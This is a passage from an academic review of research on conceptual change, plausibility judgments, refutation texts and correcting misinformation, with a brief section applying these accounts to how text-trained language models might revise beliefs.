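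Vosniadou and her co-workers replied that the critics' tasks were too easy, because a child can recognise the right picture without being able to reason with it. They also objected that fixed answers may leave out the compromise a child has in mind. When Schoultz, Säljö and Wyndhamn (2001) put a globe in front of children, the difficulties reported in earlier studies disappeared, but a globe also gives children the model that the interview was meant to find out about. *Is the world round or flat?* addressed the objection to fixed answers by offering 59 children aged 6 to 8 and 33 adults a full range of possible answers. Even the youngest children preferred the scientific ones.

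The critics have given good reason to think the 1992 counts overstate how many children hold synthetic models. The reply about recognition doesn't explain why adults fail the original test, but it does explain why success on the critics' tests is weak evidence of understanding. A child who picks the globe from a row of models may still think that people at the bottom would fall off. Perhaps some children do form a model of a hollow earth, while others invent one only because an interviewer keeps asking.

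### Seven responses to an anomaly

One can also study what people do with contradicting evidence without first settling what their knowledge is made of. Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, collected cases from the history of science, psychology and classrooms, and sorted them into seven responses:

1. Ignoring the data. Maria, a middle school student, read a passage that used milk to show that all food can be traced back to green plants. She thought it was about how people get milk from cows, and said she knew most of it already.
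2. Rejecting the data. Students who believed that a light bulb uses up electric current saw two meters show the same current on either side of it. Some of them declared that "the apparatus is bust".
3. Excluding the data from the theory. Children of 6 or 7 who thought that blocks balance in the middle received some with lead hidden at one end. They pronounced these blocks impossible to balance and didn't worry about them further.
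4. Holding the data in abeyance. An undergraduate read about experiments in quantum mechanics that conflicted with his view that everything has definite properties, whether or not anyone observes it. He answered one question with "Not sure--I'll tell you in 20 years".
5. Reinterpreting the data. A six-year-old expected a balance to tip like a seesaw with one weight in each pan. When it stayed level, the child explained that both weights were light.
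6. Making a peripheral change. A philosopher who believed that heavenly bodies were perfect spheres looked through Galileo's telescope and admitted seeing lunar mountains. He proposed that a transparent crystal sphere enclosed them, so that the moon was still perfectly round.
7. Changing the theory. In one experiment, 3 of 12 participants who thought that an object's weight determines how much water it displaces switched to volume after seeing the results.

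Chinn and Brewer derived their list of seven responses from three questions: whether the person accepts the data, whether the person explains them, and whether the theory changes. They argued that other combinations of answers were psychologically implausible, since nobody would reject a finding and then change a theory because of it. Their later test, *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998), found general support for the seven but added an eighth, professing uncertainty about whether the data are valid. The original scheme had mostly treated acceptance as yes or no.

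To predict which response a person will choose, Chinn and Brewer relied largely on how entrenched the person's belief is. A belief is entrenched if it has a lot of evidence behind it and helps to explain many other things, or if it serves a strong personal or social goal. They warned that calling a belief entrenched merely because it resists change would make the explanation circular, so in one experiment they created the entrenchment themselves. Undergraduates read that a meteor had killed the dinosaurs, some with many pieces of supporting evidence and others with only one. Those who had seen more evidence had better reasons to keep the theory, and they were less likely to abandon it when they met data against it.

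Background knowledge can make people more or less likely to change their beliefs. Chinn and Brewer cite a study in which people with better developed models of electrical circuits were more likely to change their beliefs, apparently because they could make sense of the anomalous data. But people can also use what they know to object to the data. Lord, Ross and Lepper had supporters and opponents of capital punishment read a study that contradicted their position, and both groups became less sure. Then the participants read criticisms of the study's method and became more convinced of their original view than before. Chinn and Brewer conclude that a lack of background knowledge can sometimes make it easier to change a theory.

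### What to expect of a system that learned from text

All four accounts concern people who have stood on flat ground and thrown balls. Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022) point out that children with a flat-earth theory must have got it mainly from their own intuitions and observations, since it is very unlikely that anyone told them so. They can learn that the earth is a sphere only from their culture. A language model trained only on text has no observations of its own to set against what people have written. What follows is inferred from the four accounts, which are not about language models.

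If Vosniadou is right about where presuppositions come from, a text-trained model should have little trouble with the spherical earth. It might still pick up presuppositions from the people who wrote the text. A synthetic answer would be a sign that it had. Given a document that contradicts a widely used assumption, the model would keep the assumption and produce a compromise found in neither the document nor its training text.

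Carey's account suggests that the size of a claim matters less than whether it needs new concepts. A language model that has read both Aristotelian and Newtonian physics may switch easily between their vocabularies. Given a new theory whose terms don't translate into familiar ones, it would probably use the new words but keep drawing the old inferences, much as the relativity tutor SL did with moving rods.

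If Chi is right, related mistakes should occur together. Many phrases in text treat heat and force as substances, so a language model that learned the wrong category from them would say that force gets used up and also that objects store it and pass it on. Correcting one of these statements would leave the others in place. If they all disappeared together, that would suggest that the model had moved force to a different category.

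If diSessa's knowledge-in-pieces account fits language models, a contradicting claim should change their answers to some questions and not others, depending on details of wording and situation. But uneven answers would not be enough to show that the account fits, because they could also come from how the questions are asked. The six-year-olds in Panagiotaki's study appeared to know different things when they drew the earth and when they chose among models of it. An experimenter would have to put the same question to a language model in several formats and check whether its answers vary with the physical situation or only with the format.

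## What plausibility means and how it is measured

People can understand an explanation and still find it implausible. For instance, a pupil may be able to describe how greenhouse gases trap heat, yet think human activity has only local effects and so can't change the planet's climate. Lombardi and colleagues call the difference between what scientists and laypeople find plausible a "plausibility gap". A clearer explanation may not close the gap, because the pupil already understands the science. Plausibility was one of the four conditions for conceptual change proposed in 1982, but for decades afterwards hardly anyone in the field measured it.

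### Endorsing a claim provisionally

Much of the later work builds on *Plausible Reasoning* (1976), by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. In his view, to accept a proposition as plausible is only to have "a highly provisional and conditional epistemic inclination towards it". For example, someone may find it plausible that waste water from fracking has made earthquakes more frequent in Oklahoma. If she also knows that movements of the earth's plates cause earthquakes, she may find a natural increase plausible too. She can reason with either idea without committing to it.

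For Rescher, a claim gets its plausibility from the sources that support it. These can be people, texts or principles such as a preference for simple explanations. The claim normally takes the rating of its most reliable source. If an encyclopedia rated 0.7 and a neighbour rated 0.4 both report something, its plausibility is 0.7, the same as if only the encyclopedia had reported it. Probability usually works differently, since a second independent witness makes a report more probable. A review of Rescher's *Dialectics* and *Plausible Reasoning*, signed A.S.C., says that plausibility ranks claims by the standing of whatever supports them, whereas probability weighs alternatives against one another.

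When two claims conflict, Rescher's rule is to never give up the more plausible claim for the less plausible one. The choice isn't final, because new information can lead a person to reconsider both the claim and the standards they used to judge it.

### Corroboration, complexity and conjecture

The cognitive scientists Connell and Keane (2006), in *A Model of Plausibility*, describe a computer program that predicts how plausible people will find a short scenario. They define plausibility as fit with prior knowledge and divide this fit into three factors:

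- Corroboration: how many separate pieces of prior knowledge support the scenario.
- Complexity: how long or convoluted an explanation it needs.
- Conjecture: how far the explanation depends on things that the scenario doesn't mention.

"The balloon landed on the pin and burst" does well on all three. If the balloon melts instead, the reader has to assume the pin was extremely hot.

The program stores knowledge as conditions. An animal may growl, for example, because it is in pain or because it is hunting. Given "The pack saw the fox. The hounds growled", the program looks for every chain of conditions that would explain the growling. In one chain, the hounds growl at the fox because they are hunting it, which is possible because dogs are predators and foxes are prey. The number of chains measures corroboration, and their average length measures complexity. To measure conjecture, the program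 counts the chains that don't assume anything unmentioned, such as the arrival of another animal.

It then combines the three numbers into a score from 0 to 10. Three chains with an average length of three, none of them hypothetical, give a score of 6.5. A fourth such chain raises the score to 7.1. If one of the original three is hypothetical, the score falls to 6.1.

Connell and Keane compared the program's scores with the average ratings that people gave to the same sentences. One set of scenarios began with "The waitress dropped the cup":

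| Second sentence | Program's score | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The cup smashed. | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| The cup was delicate. | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| The cup glistened. | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| The cup floated. | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The correlation between the program's scores and people's average ratings was 0.776 across 60 sentence pairs, so the scores accounted for about 60% of the variation in the ratings. That is a good result for three numbers, especially because the researchers did not adjust the stored knowledge to match the ratings. But the scenarios were everyday events that everyone understands, and it is much harder to list what a twelve-year-old knows that is relevant to the causes of climate change.

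People's ratings also depend on which connections they think of. *Making the Implausible Plausible* (Connell, 2004) reports two experiments in which people found normally implausible scenarios more plausible when they were encouraged to connect the events.

### Plausibility as one feature of a message

Dole and Sinatra proposed the Cognitive Reconstruction of Knowledge Model in 1998 to explain conceptual change, which was not the aim of Rescher or of Connell and Keane. They followed Pintrich and his co-authors in giving motivation a large role, and they borrowed from research on persuasion. In their theory, how deeply a person engages with a message affects whether the person's concept changes strongly, weakly or not at all.

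The *Cognitive Reconstruction of Knowledge Model*, a chart from the US National Center for Science Education (NCSE) adapted from their article, lists what engagement depends on. It includes how strong and coherent the existing concept is, how committed the person is to it, and how motivated they are. Dissatisfaction, the first of the 1982 conditions, is only one possible motive here, alongside personal relevance, the social context and a liking for hard thinking. Engagement also depends on whether the person finds the message comprehensible, coherent, plausible and rhetorically compelling.

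This theory explains why a plausible message may change nothing, since a bored pupil may never think about it. It explains much less about how people judge whether a message is plausible. Sinatra later worked on that problem with Doug Lombardi and Michael Nussbaum, and they published a model in 2016.

### A pupil judges an explanation of climate change

Lombardi and colleagues illustrate their model with an imaginary middle school student, Keisha. She has read online that the sun is causing climate change by sending more energy to the earth. Her teacher now says that human activities are the cause.

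Keisha first screens the teacher's explanation, mostly without noticing that she is doing so. The model has five screening principles, though Lombardi and his co-authors suspect that not all of them operate every time:

1. Fit with background knowledge. The teacher's explanation conflicts with what Keisha has read.
2. Complexity. The topic is complicated, which counts against the explanation.
3. Conjecture. She has heard that scientists are unsure how much humans affect the climate, so the explanation sounds like guesswork.
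4. Credibility of the source. She trusts her teacher on science, and this counts in the explanation's favour.
5. Mental shortcuts and biases. An unusual spring blizzard has just hit her town. Because it comes to mind so easily, it makes warming seem less likely.

The first three come largely from Connell and Keane, and the emphasis on sources comes from Rescher. Only one of the five supports the teacher's explanation, so Keisha at first finds it less plausible than the explanation about the sun.

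Plausibility judgments range from implicit (quick and effortless) to explicit (deliberate). Lombardi and colleagues think they are usually implicit. They cite experiments in which people took longer to read implausible sentences, apparently without deciding to evaluate them. Emotion and motivation affect how much thought people put into the judgment. For example, when the teacher shows a graph of rising temperatures, Keisha remembers her father dismissing a climate documentary as politics. She becomes angry and doesn't think the explanation through.

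A study of teachers by Lombardi and Sinatra gives some support to this idea. Teachers who felt angrier about teaching climate change found human-caused change less plausible, and so did those with a stronger desire for definite answers. Anger may have made the claim seem less plausible, or finding it implausible may have made teachers angry about having to teach it.

The next step is reappraisal, in which a person reconsiders an earlier plausibility judgment. The following day, Keisha's class considers how well several pieces of evidence support each explanation. One shows that the sun's energy has fallen over the past 30 years while temperatures have risen. This makes her curious, so she compares the explanations deliberately and comes to find human activity a more plausible cause than the sun.

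What happens next depends on how the two explanations compare:

- If the new explanation is less plausible than the old one, there is no potential for conceptual change.
- If they are about equally plausible, the potential is weak, and something else may tip the balance.
- If the new one is more plausible, the potential is strong, provided that no other factor overrides the judgment.

These are regions on a continuum, and the model predicts only a potential for change. Keisha might find the human cause more plausible and still keep her old idea, for example because her teacher says the major effects are decades away and she stops caring about the topic. Lombardi and his co-authors also call this a weak potential, although they define weak potential as finding the explanations about equally plausible. The model is hard to prove wrong if researchers may cite an overriding factor whenever a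 pupil fails to change. To test it, they would have to say in advance which factors can override plausibility and measure them.

Lombardi, Sinatra and colleagues (2024) are still building a broader theory of how scientific thinking develops, in which plausibility is one component.

### How plausibility differs from neighbouring ideas

Suppose Keisha rates both explanations 8 out of 10 for plausibility. Her ratings are consistent, because as far as she knows either explanation could be true. But if they can't both be true, she can't consistently give each a probability of 0.8, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 or less.

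Plausibility is also ordinal, meaning it ranks explanations without measuring the distances between them. An explanation rated 8 is more plausible than one rated 4, but not twice as plausible.

Coherence is a narrower idea than plausibility. As the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird pointed out, a story can be perfectly coherent and still describe bizarre events. Lombardi and colleagues therefore think that Connell and Keane's definition is incomplete. An explanation is more plausible when it fits what a person already knows, but also when it comes from someone trustworthy.

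Credibility, in turn, belongs to the source. Keisha finds her teacher credible and at first finds the teacher's explanation implausible.

Comprehensibility is harder to separate from plausibility because each affects the other. Readers find implausible texts harder to understand than plausible ones of similar structure, perhaps because readers unconsciously rearrange the content until it makes better sense. This is partly why Lombardi and his co-authors doubt that people always understand a text before judging its plausibility.

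Believing a claim involves more commitment than finding it plausible. Someone who believes that humans are changing the climate is prepared to assert it, but someone who only finds it plausible may not be. Psychologists have often used "plausible" and "believable" interchangeably, and participants in their experiments may do the same.

### The classroom study of 2013

The best-known test of these ideas used an early version of the model. Lombardi, Sinatra and Nussbaum (2013), in *Plausibility reappraisals and shifts in middle school students’ climate change conceptions*, worked with seventh-grade Earth science classes at a school in the southwestern United States. They had earlier followed 83 undergraduates through a semester and found no significant change in how plausible the students thought human-caused climate change was, even though one of the courses was entirely about climate. They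 suspected that the students had never had to weigh human causes against a rival explanation.

The researchers randomly assigned half of 14 classes to a new activity and half to one from the regular curriculum. Both activities took two class periods, about 90 minutes, and used the same four evidence texts. In the new activity, each pupil completed a model-evidence link diagram, drawing arrows from each piece of evidence to two explanations, human activity and the sun. The shape of the arrow showed whether the evidence supported the explanation, strongly supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. In a pilot study, a version with six pieces of evidence had produced no significant change, perhaps because it was too much for the pupils to handle. In the comparison classes, pupils answered questions about the evidence and used it to predict the future climate, but did not weigh the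 two explanations.

Before and after the lessons, pupils rated the plausibility of each explanation from 1 ("greatly implausible or even impossible") to 10 ("highly plausible"). The researchers analysed the difference between the two ratings, which could run from −9 to +9, with positive numbers favouring the human cause. They also gave a knowledge questionnaire with possible scores from 34 to 170. The results cover 169 pupils:

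| Measure | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility difference | Diagram | −0.30 | 1.60 |
| Plausibility difference | Comparison | 0.04 | −0.19 |
| Knowledge | Diagram | 92.3 | 95.5 |
| Knowledge | Comparison | 91.5 | 90.7 |

Before the lessons, pupils on average found the two explanations about equally plausible. Only the diagram classes then moved towards the human cause. The contrast between the diagram and comparison classes accounted for roughly 6% of the relevant variation in plausibility scores (η² = 0.061) and 5% in knowledge scores (η² = 0.053). The researchers class the plausibility effect as medium and the knowledge effect as small. The knowledge gain of 3.2 points is a little over a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of the spread of pupils' scores.

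Six months later, 96 pupils took the knowledge test again. The diagram group had kept its gain, averaging 89.9 before the lessons, 92.8 just after them and 92.6 on this later test, while the comparison group stayed at about 88. This is encouraging for 90 minutes of teaching, but the overall test of whether the groups had changed differently was not statistically significant in this smaller sample (p = 0.074), and the researchers relied on follow-up comparisons that were significant. They did not ask for plausibility ratings again, so nobody knows whether the pupils still found the human cause more plausible.

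The evidence that pupils rebuilt a concept is weaker than the evidence that they learned something. The knowledge questionnaire asked how far climate scientists would agree with each statement, so a pupil could improve by learning what scientists think without changing her own mind. Six of the statements concerned the causes of climate change, and the diagram group's answers changed significantly on only two. Pupils agreed more strongly that scientists blame humans, and less strongly that scientists blame changes in the earth's orbit. Their answers about the sun's energy, the explanation they had spent the lesson weighing, did not change significantly.

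The activities also differed in more than the number of explanations. Pupils in the diagram classes read a paragraph on how contradictory evidence changes scientific knowledge, and their teachers stressed that such evidence generally counts most when scientists judge plausibility. When the pupils later rated plausibility, they may have had a fair idea of how they were expected to rate it.

### Later studies by the same team

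In a quasi-experiment with high school pupils, Lombardi, Bailey and colleagues (2018, *Scaffolding scientific thinking*) came closer to isolating the effect of comparing explanations. They tested the diagram with both a scientific explanation and a rival, the diagram with only the scientific explanation, and a table in place of the diagram. Plausibility and knowledge scores rose when pupils weighed two explanations, in either format, and did not change when they weighed one. So the arrows probably matter less than having a rival explanation to compare.

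The size of the benefit varies with the topic. *High School Students’ Evaluations, Plausibility (Re) Appraisals, and Knowledge* used the diagrams for climate change, fracking and earthquakes, wetlands, and the formation of the moon. Some effects were large, such as those for fracking and earthquakes, but the effects for wetlands were small.

Schoute, Bailey and Lombardi (2024), in *Learning about science topics of social relevance*, repeated the work with nearly 300 students from middle school to university. Each student completed an ordinary diagram, then one in which they chose two of three explanations and four of eight pieces of evidence. Judgments and knowledge again moved towards the scientific explanation, with small to medium effects. The researchers had expected more choice to help, as it seemed to in their pilot studies, but found no difference between the two diagrams. Since every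 student did the ordinary diagram first, practice or boredom could have hidden a difference.

### Do the ratings measure plausibility, and does plausibility cause learning?

A pupil who circles 8 on a plausibility scale may mean that the explanation could be true, that it probably is, or that she believes it. Lombardi and colleagues admit that participants may have mixed these ideas. But they note that people often rated two rival explanations as highly plausible, which would make little sense if the ratings were probabilities.

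That defence assumes participants thought only one of the explanations could be right. But a pupil may well think that greenhouse gases and the sun both contribute to warming. She can then consistently give each a probability of 0.8, as long as she gives at least 0.6 to both contributing. Researchers could rule this out by telling participants that exactly one explanation is true, or by asking separately for plausibility, probability and belief and checking whether the answers differ.

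The scoring in the 2013 study makes the problem worse. A pupil who rates both explanations 8 gets the same difference score, zero, as one who rates both 2. The score therefore loses the pattern that is supposed to distinguish plausibility from probability. The researchers also subtracted and averaged the ratings as if the steps on the scale were equal, but the steps in an ordinal judgment may not be equal.

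It is also unclear whether finding an explanation more plausible causes students to learn. Schoute and colleagues fitted a mediation model, which estimates how much of the relation between two variables is explained by a third. Students who evaluated the evidence better also made more scientific plausibility judgments, and students who made such judgments knew more. This pattern replicated the team's earlier findings and is what the 2016 model predicts. But the researchers measured plausibility without manipulating it, so students might have found the scientific explanation more plausible because they had learned more, or diligent students might have done better on all three measures. The pattern also varied between activities. In *climate crisis learning through scaffolded instructional tools*, changes in plausibility seemed to drive the gains in knowledge about extreme weather, while the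 activity on climate change may have reached the limit of its usefulness for learning.

An experimenter could better test whether plausibility affects learning by varying it while keeping the content the same. For instance, they could attribute the same text to a more or less trustworthy author, then test what readers learned. Even then, readers might learn more from the trusted author only because they read that version more carefully.

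## Controlled experiments on correcting people

Most experiments on correction are simpler than a ninety-minute lesson about climate change. Participants read a page that contradicts something they believe, and researchers compare their later answers with those of people who read a different page. This design makes it easier to show that the text caused the change. But many of these experiments concern single facts, such as whether Napoleon was very short, so they provide less evidence about how people revise central concepts.

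### Texts that refute a misconception

A refutation text states a common misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct idea. Will, Masad and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of refutation texts on generating explanations*, used ten of them, written as short stories. In one, a meteor lands near Kate while she is out running, and she warns the crowd that gathers not to touch it because it will be hot. Her neighbour Jerry says it shouldn't be. He explains that the meteor's speed melts its outer layer, but this layer quickly blows off, and the inside has no time to heat up because meteors conduct heat poorly. Later the story states that meteors landing on Earth are always cold.

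The control version has the same opening, ending and sentence about cold meteors, but Kate doesn't mention heat, and Jerry goes home to fetch his astrophysics book. Each of 75 undergraduates read five refutation stories and five control stories, then marked ten statements true or false and gave reasons. On average, they gave accurate reasons for about 3.5 of the five refutation topics and 1.5 of the five control topics.

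That is a big difference, but the control story leaves out the explanation as well as the refutation, so either could have produced it. The usual comparison is stricter. An expository text gives the same correct information as the refutation text, including the explanation, and leaves out only the misconception. Mason and Geller (2025), in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, wrote pairs of texts that differed only in this way. Their 95 undergraduates judged six misconceptions, read a refutation text about three of them and an expository text about the other three, and judged all six again. The percentages show how often they called a misconception true:

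| Text | Before reading | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Expository | 66% | 40% | 45% |

A plain explanation helped a good deal, and the refutation helped more. Part of the refutation's advantage may be trivial, since a student who has read that a statement is wrong knows what to answer when the same statement appears on the test.

Mason and Geller also asked students how surprising and how confusing they found each text. Among students who had held the misconception, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale nearly tripled the odds of giving it up on the immediate test. Confusion ratings did not predict whether students gave it up. Surprise may have made students pay more attention to the correct information. But they rated their surprise after reading, so they may also have been surprised because the text had just changed their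 minds.

In the latest meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) pooled 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Refutation texts increased accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations more than other texts did, or by 0.36 in studies that adjusted for participants' prior beliefs. With an effect of this size, the average reader of a refutation text does better than about 64% of those who read the other text. The researchers found no reliable effect on attitudes or emotions, but only seven studies measured each.

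They then tested whether the benefit of refutation texts depends on conditions such as the topic, the readers' level of education and the delay before the test. None made a reliable difference, and they concluded that the texts work with little variation across settings. That conclusion is hard to accept because their 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new study would fall, runs from −0.53 to 1.26. The average benefit is well established, but a teacher who writes a new refutation text could easily find that it does nothing, and nobody can yet predict which texts will fail.

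### Why it may help to activate both ideas

A refutation text repeats the very idea it is supposed to remove. The psychologists Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien explain why this might help in their Knowledge Revision Components framework, which Will and colleagues summarise as five principles. Applied to Kate's meteor, they are:

1. Encoding. A reader who has learned that meteors are hot cannot erase this from long-term memory.
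2. Passive activation. Reading about a meteor can bring the idea of heat back to mind without any effort.
3. Co-activation. The story mentions the heat and then denies it, so the reader has both ideas in mind at once and can notice that they conflict.
4. Integration. The reader connects the new idea with the old one in memory.
5. Competing activation. The melted layer and the poor conduction of heat support the new idea. The more such support the reader connects with it, the more activation it draws away from the old idea.

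This framework differs from the theory that Posner and colleagues proposed in 1982. In the framework, the correct idea outcompetes the old one, which stays in memory. Readers only have to notice that two statements conflict, whereas in the 1982 theory they have to lose confidence in a whole way of thinking. Readers slow down when they reach the correct information in a refutation text, as if the old idea were interfering, which gives the framework some support. According to Will and colleagues, earlier experiments by Kendeou's group suggest that the explanation ultimately determines whether knowledge changes.

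The framework is less clear about how much the refutation itself should add. If a story about a meteor can bring heat to mind by itself, an expository text should often activate both ideas too. Danielson and colleagues found no moderating conditions, and they take this as support for the framework because a basic memory process should work for everyone. That argument is weak because none of those comparisons recorded what readers had in mind. The researchers also propose a better test, measuring readers' working memory (the capacity to keep several things in mind at once).

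The framework and most of the experiments reveal little about conceptual change in the strict sense. Will and colleagues point out that the ten misconceptions they studied were individual beliefs, which are easier to revise than more complex ones. Danielson and colleagues count a correction as conceptual change only if the reader has reorganised related knowledge. For example, someone who learns that COVID-19 vaccines don't cause infertility may understand viruses and infertility no better than before, whereas learning how the greenhouse effect works could change a reader's whole understanding of global warming.

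### Using information after its retraction

People can accept that information was wrong and still reason from it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and the best-known demonstration comes from Johnson and Seifert (1994). Their participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message reported that a closet contained cans of paint and gas cylinders, and a later one reported that the closet had been empty. Participants then answered questions about the fire, such as what could have caused the explosions. Many still referred to the paint or the gas, including people who remembered the correction.

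Participants relied on the retracted information much less when the messages also offered another cause, such as evidence of arson. A bare retraction leaves the explosions unexplained, and people apparently prefer a discredited explanation to none. Posner and colleagues expected people to keep a flawed concept for much the same reason. Like the relativity interviews, the questions about the fire separate what someone will say about a claim from how the person uses it. Later retraction tests on language models try to do the same.

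*Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found that corrections reduced belief in misinformation by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, compared with no correction. But corrected people still differed by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations from people who had never received the misinformation. More of the misinformation persisted when people had thought of reasons to support it. These effects are much larger than the 0.37 for refutation texts, but the two kinds of experiment are hard to compare. The misinformation in a correction experiment can be a detail participants have just learned, such as a fictional closet being full of paint, rather than something they have believed for years. Also, the comparison group in a refutation study usually reads the correct information too.

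Researchers disagree about how well corrections work for scientific misinformation. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) reported that corrections were unsuccessful on average, with an effect of 0.19 that was not statistically significant. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, later noted that Chan and Albarracín had found coding mistakes and were correcting the article, without changing its major conclusions. The corrected effect was 0.11. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputed the conclusion that corrections are unsuccessful on average.

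The dispute is about which groups to compare. Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 2 out of 10 if they have never heard it, at 8 after hearing it and at 4 after a correction. The correction has removed four points of false belief and left two points more than in people who never heard the claim. Averaging these results as +4 and −2 gives +1, which describes neither effect. In *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín defended combining the two kinds of comparison. They argued that the original experiments measured one or both, that a meta-analysis has to integrate different effects, and that their approach suited their aim of finding out what makes corrections more or less successful. That may justify the approach for their purpose, but the average still doesn't show whether a correction is better than no correction.

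The format of a correction seems to matter little. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, found in four experiments that format made little difference to how much people kept relying on the misinformation. Established conspiracy beliefs are harder to shift. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis with an average effect of only 0.16, in which alternative explanations were among the better methods.

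### What became of the backfire effect

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. Researchers called this a backfire effect. Danielson and colleagues describe three of the ways researchers proposed it could happen. Too many counterarguments might overwhelm readers, repeating a myth might make it more familiar, or a correction might threaten readers' values and provoke them to argue against it.

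Larger studies mostly failed to find a backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose politically divisive claims, which should have made backfire likely, but no correction produced it. Danielson and colleagues also found no sign of widespread backfire in refutation studies, and they cite other researchers who consider such effects rare and small.

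These results show that backfire is a poor reason to avoid corrections, though it may still happen with a few readers without showing up in the average. Even in the capital punishment study that Chinn and Brewer described, people hardened their views only after reading criticisms of the contradictory evidence.

### Explaining a contradiction away

In the experiments described so far, researchers told people what was wrong. In two other studies, researchers presented people with a contradiction and left them to work out more of the correction themselves.

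Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs*, studied how people explain contradictions to everyday rules, such as that worried people find it difficult to concentrate. If you hear that someone is worried, and then that she has no difficulty concentrating, you can restore consistency by changing the rule or by deciding that she isn't worried after all. In the first experiment, 62 people explained nine such contradictions. Of the answers the researchers could classify, 83% implied changing or dropping a rule. A typical explanation was that people with good coping strategies can concentrate even when worried.

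In a second experiment, 60 people received explanations like this one, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and revised the statements themselves. This time, 86% of the revisions changed a rule or several statements instead of a single fact. The researchers call these revisions "non-minimal" because logicians have traditionally held that a reasoner should give up as little as possible, and a general rule carries more information than a fact about one person.

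The label exaggerates how much people gave up. Someone who makes an exception for good copers keeps most of the rule, and the researchers concede that a standard logical approach would allow changing either the rule or the fact. The explanations in the second experiment also directed people towards the rule. A third experiment gives better evidence, because it replaced each general rule with four specific instances and counted how many statements people changed. In the simplest problems one change was enough, but people made 2.14 on average. In the most complex, which needed at most two, they made 3.81. Overall, 67% of revisions changed more statements than necessary. This seems sensible if people believed the explanation, since good coping strategies would presumably help in the other cases too.

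*Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* (Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado, 2024) starts from an unpublished study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read a psychologist's sketch of Tom W., a high school student who is orderly, likes science fiction and has little sympathy for others. They also read that the sketch came from tests of uncertain validity. Participants guessed what Tom went on to study, learned that he was training to teach handicapped children, and explained how this fitted the sketch.

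Only 8% gave the obvious answer, that the tests were wrong, while 75% invented an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption that let them keep the sketch. One wrote that Tom "may have had some trouble growing up" and wanted to help other children. In a story about social relations, 42% doubted the original report and 47% invented an auxiliary hypothesis. In a story about the physical world, the figures were 60% and 35%. The researchers suggest that people may defend beliefs about the physical world less because those beliefs matter less to their sense of who they are. They also note that the evidence in the social and physical stories may simply have been more concrete.

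A second experiment made it easier to blame a source by giving participants two conflicting reports with clues about each report's credibility. Participants still invented auxiliary hypotheses in 27% of cases. The researchers found no effect of credibility, but with 29 participants they could easily have missed one.

Inventing a hypothesis about Tom is not necessarily a mistake. Unsympathetic people do sometimes become teachers, and the question called for a theory connecting the two pieces of information. In some Bayesian models, adding such a hypothesis is rational when the original belief has enough support.

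The two studies also classify similar explanations differently. "She has good coping strategies" and "Tom had trouble growing up" each add a condition under which both pieces of information can be true. Vasileiou and colleagues count the first as a larger revision than necessary, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues count the second as a way to avoid revision. To decide between these descriptions, a researcher would have to ask what the person now expects of other worried people, or of the next student with a personality like Tom's.

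### Old ideas beside new ones

If readers cannot erase a misconception, as Kendeou and O'Brien hold, it should still affect people who know the correct answer. Researchers call the survival of an old concept beside the new one coexistence, and they often look for it by timing people's answers. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012) asked adults to judge scientific statements as quickly as possible in ten domains, including astronomy, evolution and mechanics. People were slower and less accurate when science and intuition disagreed. For example, they took longer to judge the statement that the earth revolves around the sun than the statement that the moon revolves around the earth.

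The delay might instead come from word association. People often hear that the sun rises and seldom that the earth moves, so the words in the scientific statement may be less closely associated with each other. Word association can mislead people even when they hold no mistaken theory. For example, most people agree that cows drink milk, although cows drink water.

Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, tried to separate the influence of association from that of intuitive theory. They gave each of 134 undergraduates 400 statements about life and matter. They measured association by counting how many published documents that mention a statement's subject, such as crocodiles, also contain its key word, such as "alive". To measure intuitive theory, they had students rate each subject. For life, students rated the extent to which it moves on its own,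 has goals and senses its surroundings. For matter, they rated whether people can see, feel and lift it.

| Statement | Correct answers | Average time | Intuitive rating (1–5) | Documents with "alive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodiles are alive. | 100% | 745 ms | 4.8 | 1.38% |
| Willows are alive. | 91% | 958 ms | 3.1 | 0.53% |
| Tables are alive. | 100% | 903 ms | 1.1 | 0.18% |
| Fire is alive. | 77% | 1,191 ms | 2.2 | 0.61% |

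Across the statements, the intuitive ratings explained 35% of the variation in accuracy and 26% in response time. The document counts explained 10% and 5%. Each measure still predicted the responses after the researchers controlled for the other. Word association therefore contributes to the delay, but the document counts leave most of the effect unexplained.

Shtulman and Legare acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favoured the ratings. The ratings came from the same students who did the speeded task, while the documents came from many writers and were more formal than everyday speech. The counts also ignored word order, so "the sun revolves around the earth" and "the earth revolves around the sun" would score the same. A subtler measure of association might predict more, but it might do so because it picks up people's theories from the way they write.

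High ratings also don't necessarily show that people have a theory. A willow scores lower than a crocodile partly because it is a less typical living thing, and people are generally slower to classify less typical examples. They take longer to agree that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, even though hardly anyone has a rival theory about penguins. People could have trouble classifying fire for a similar reason, because it resembles an animal.

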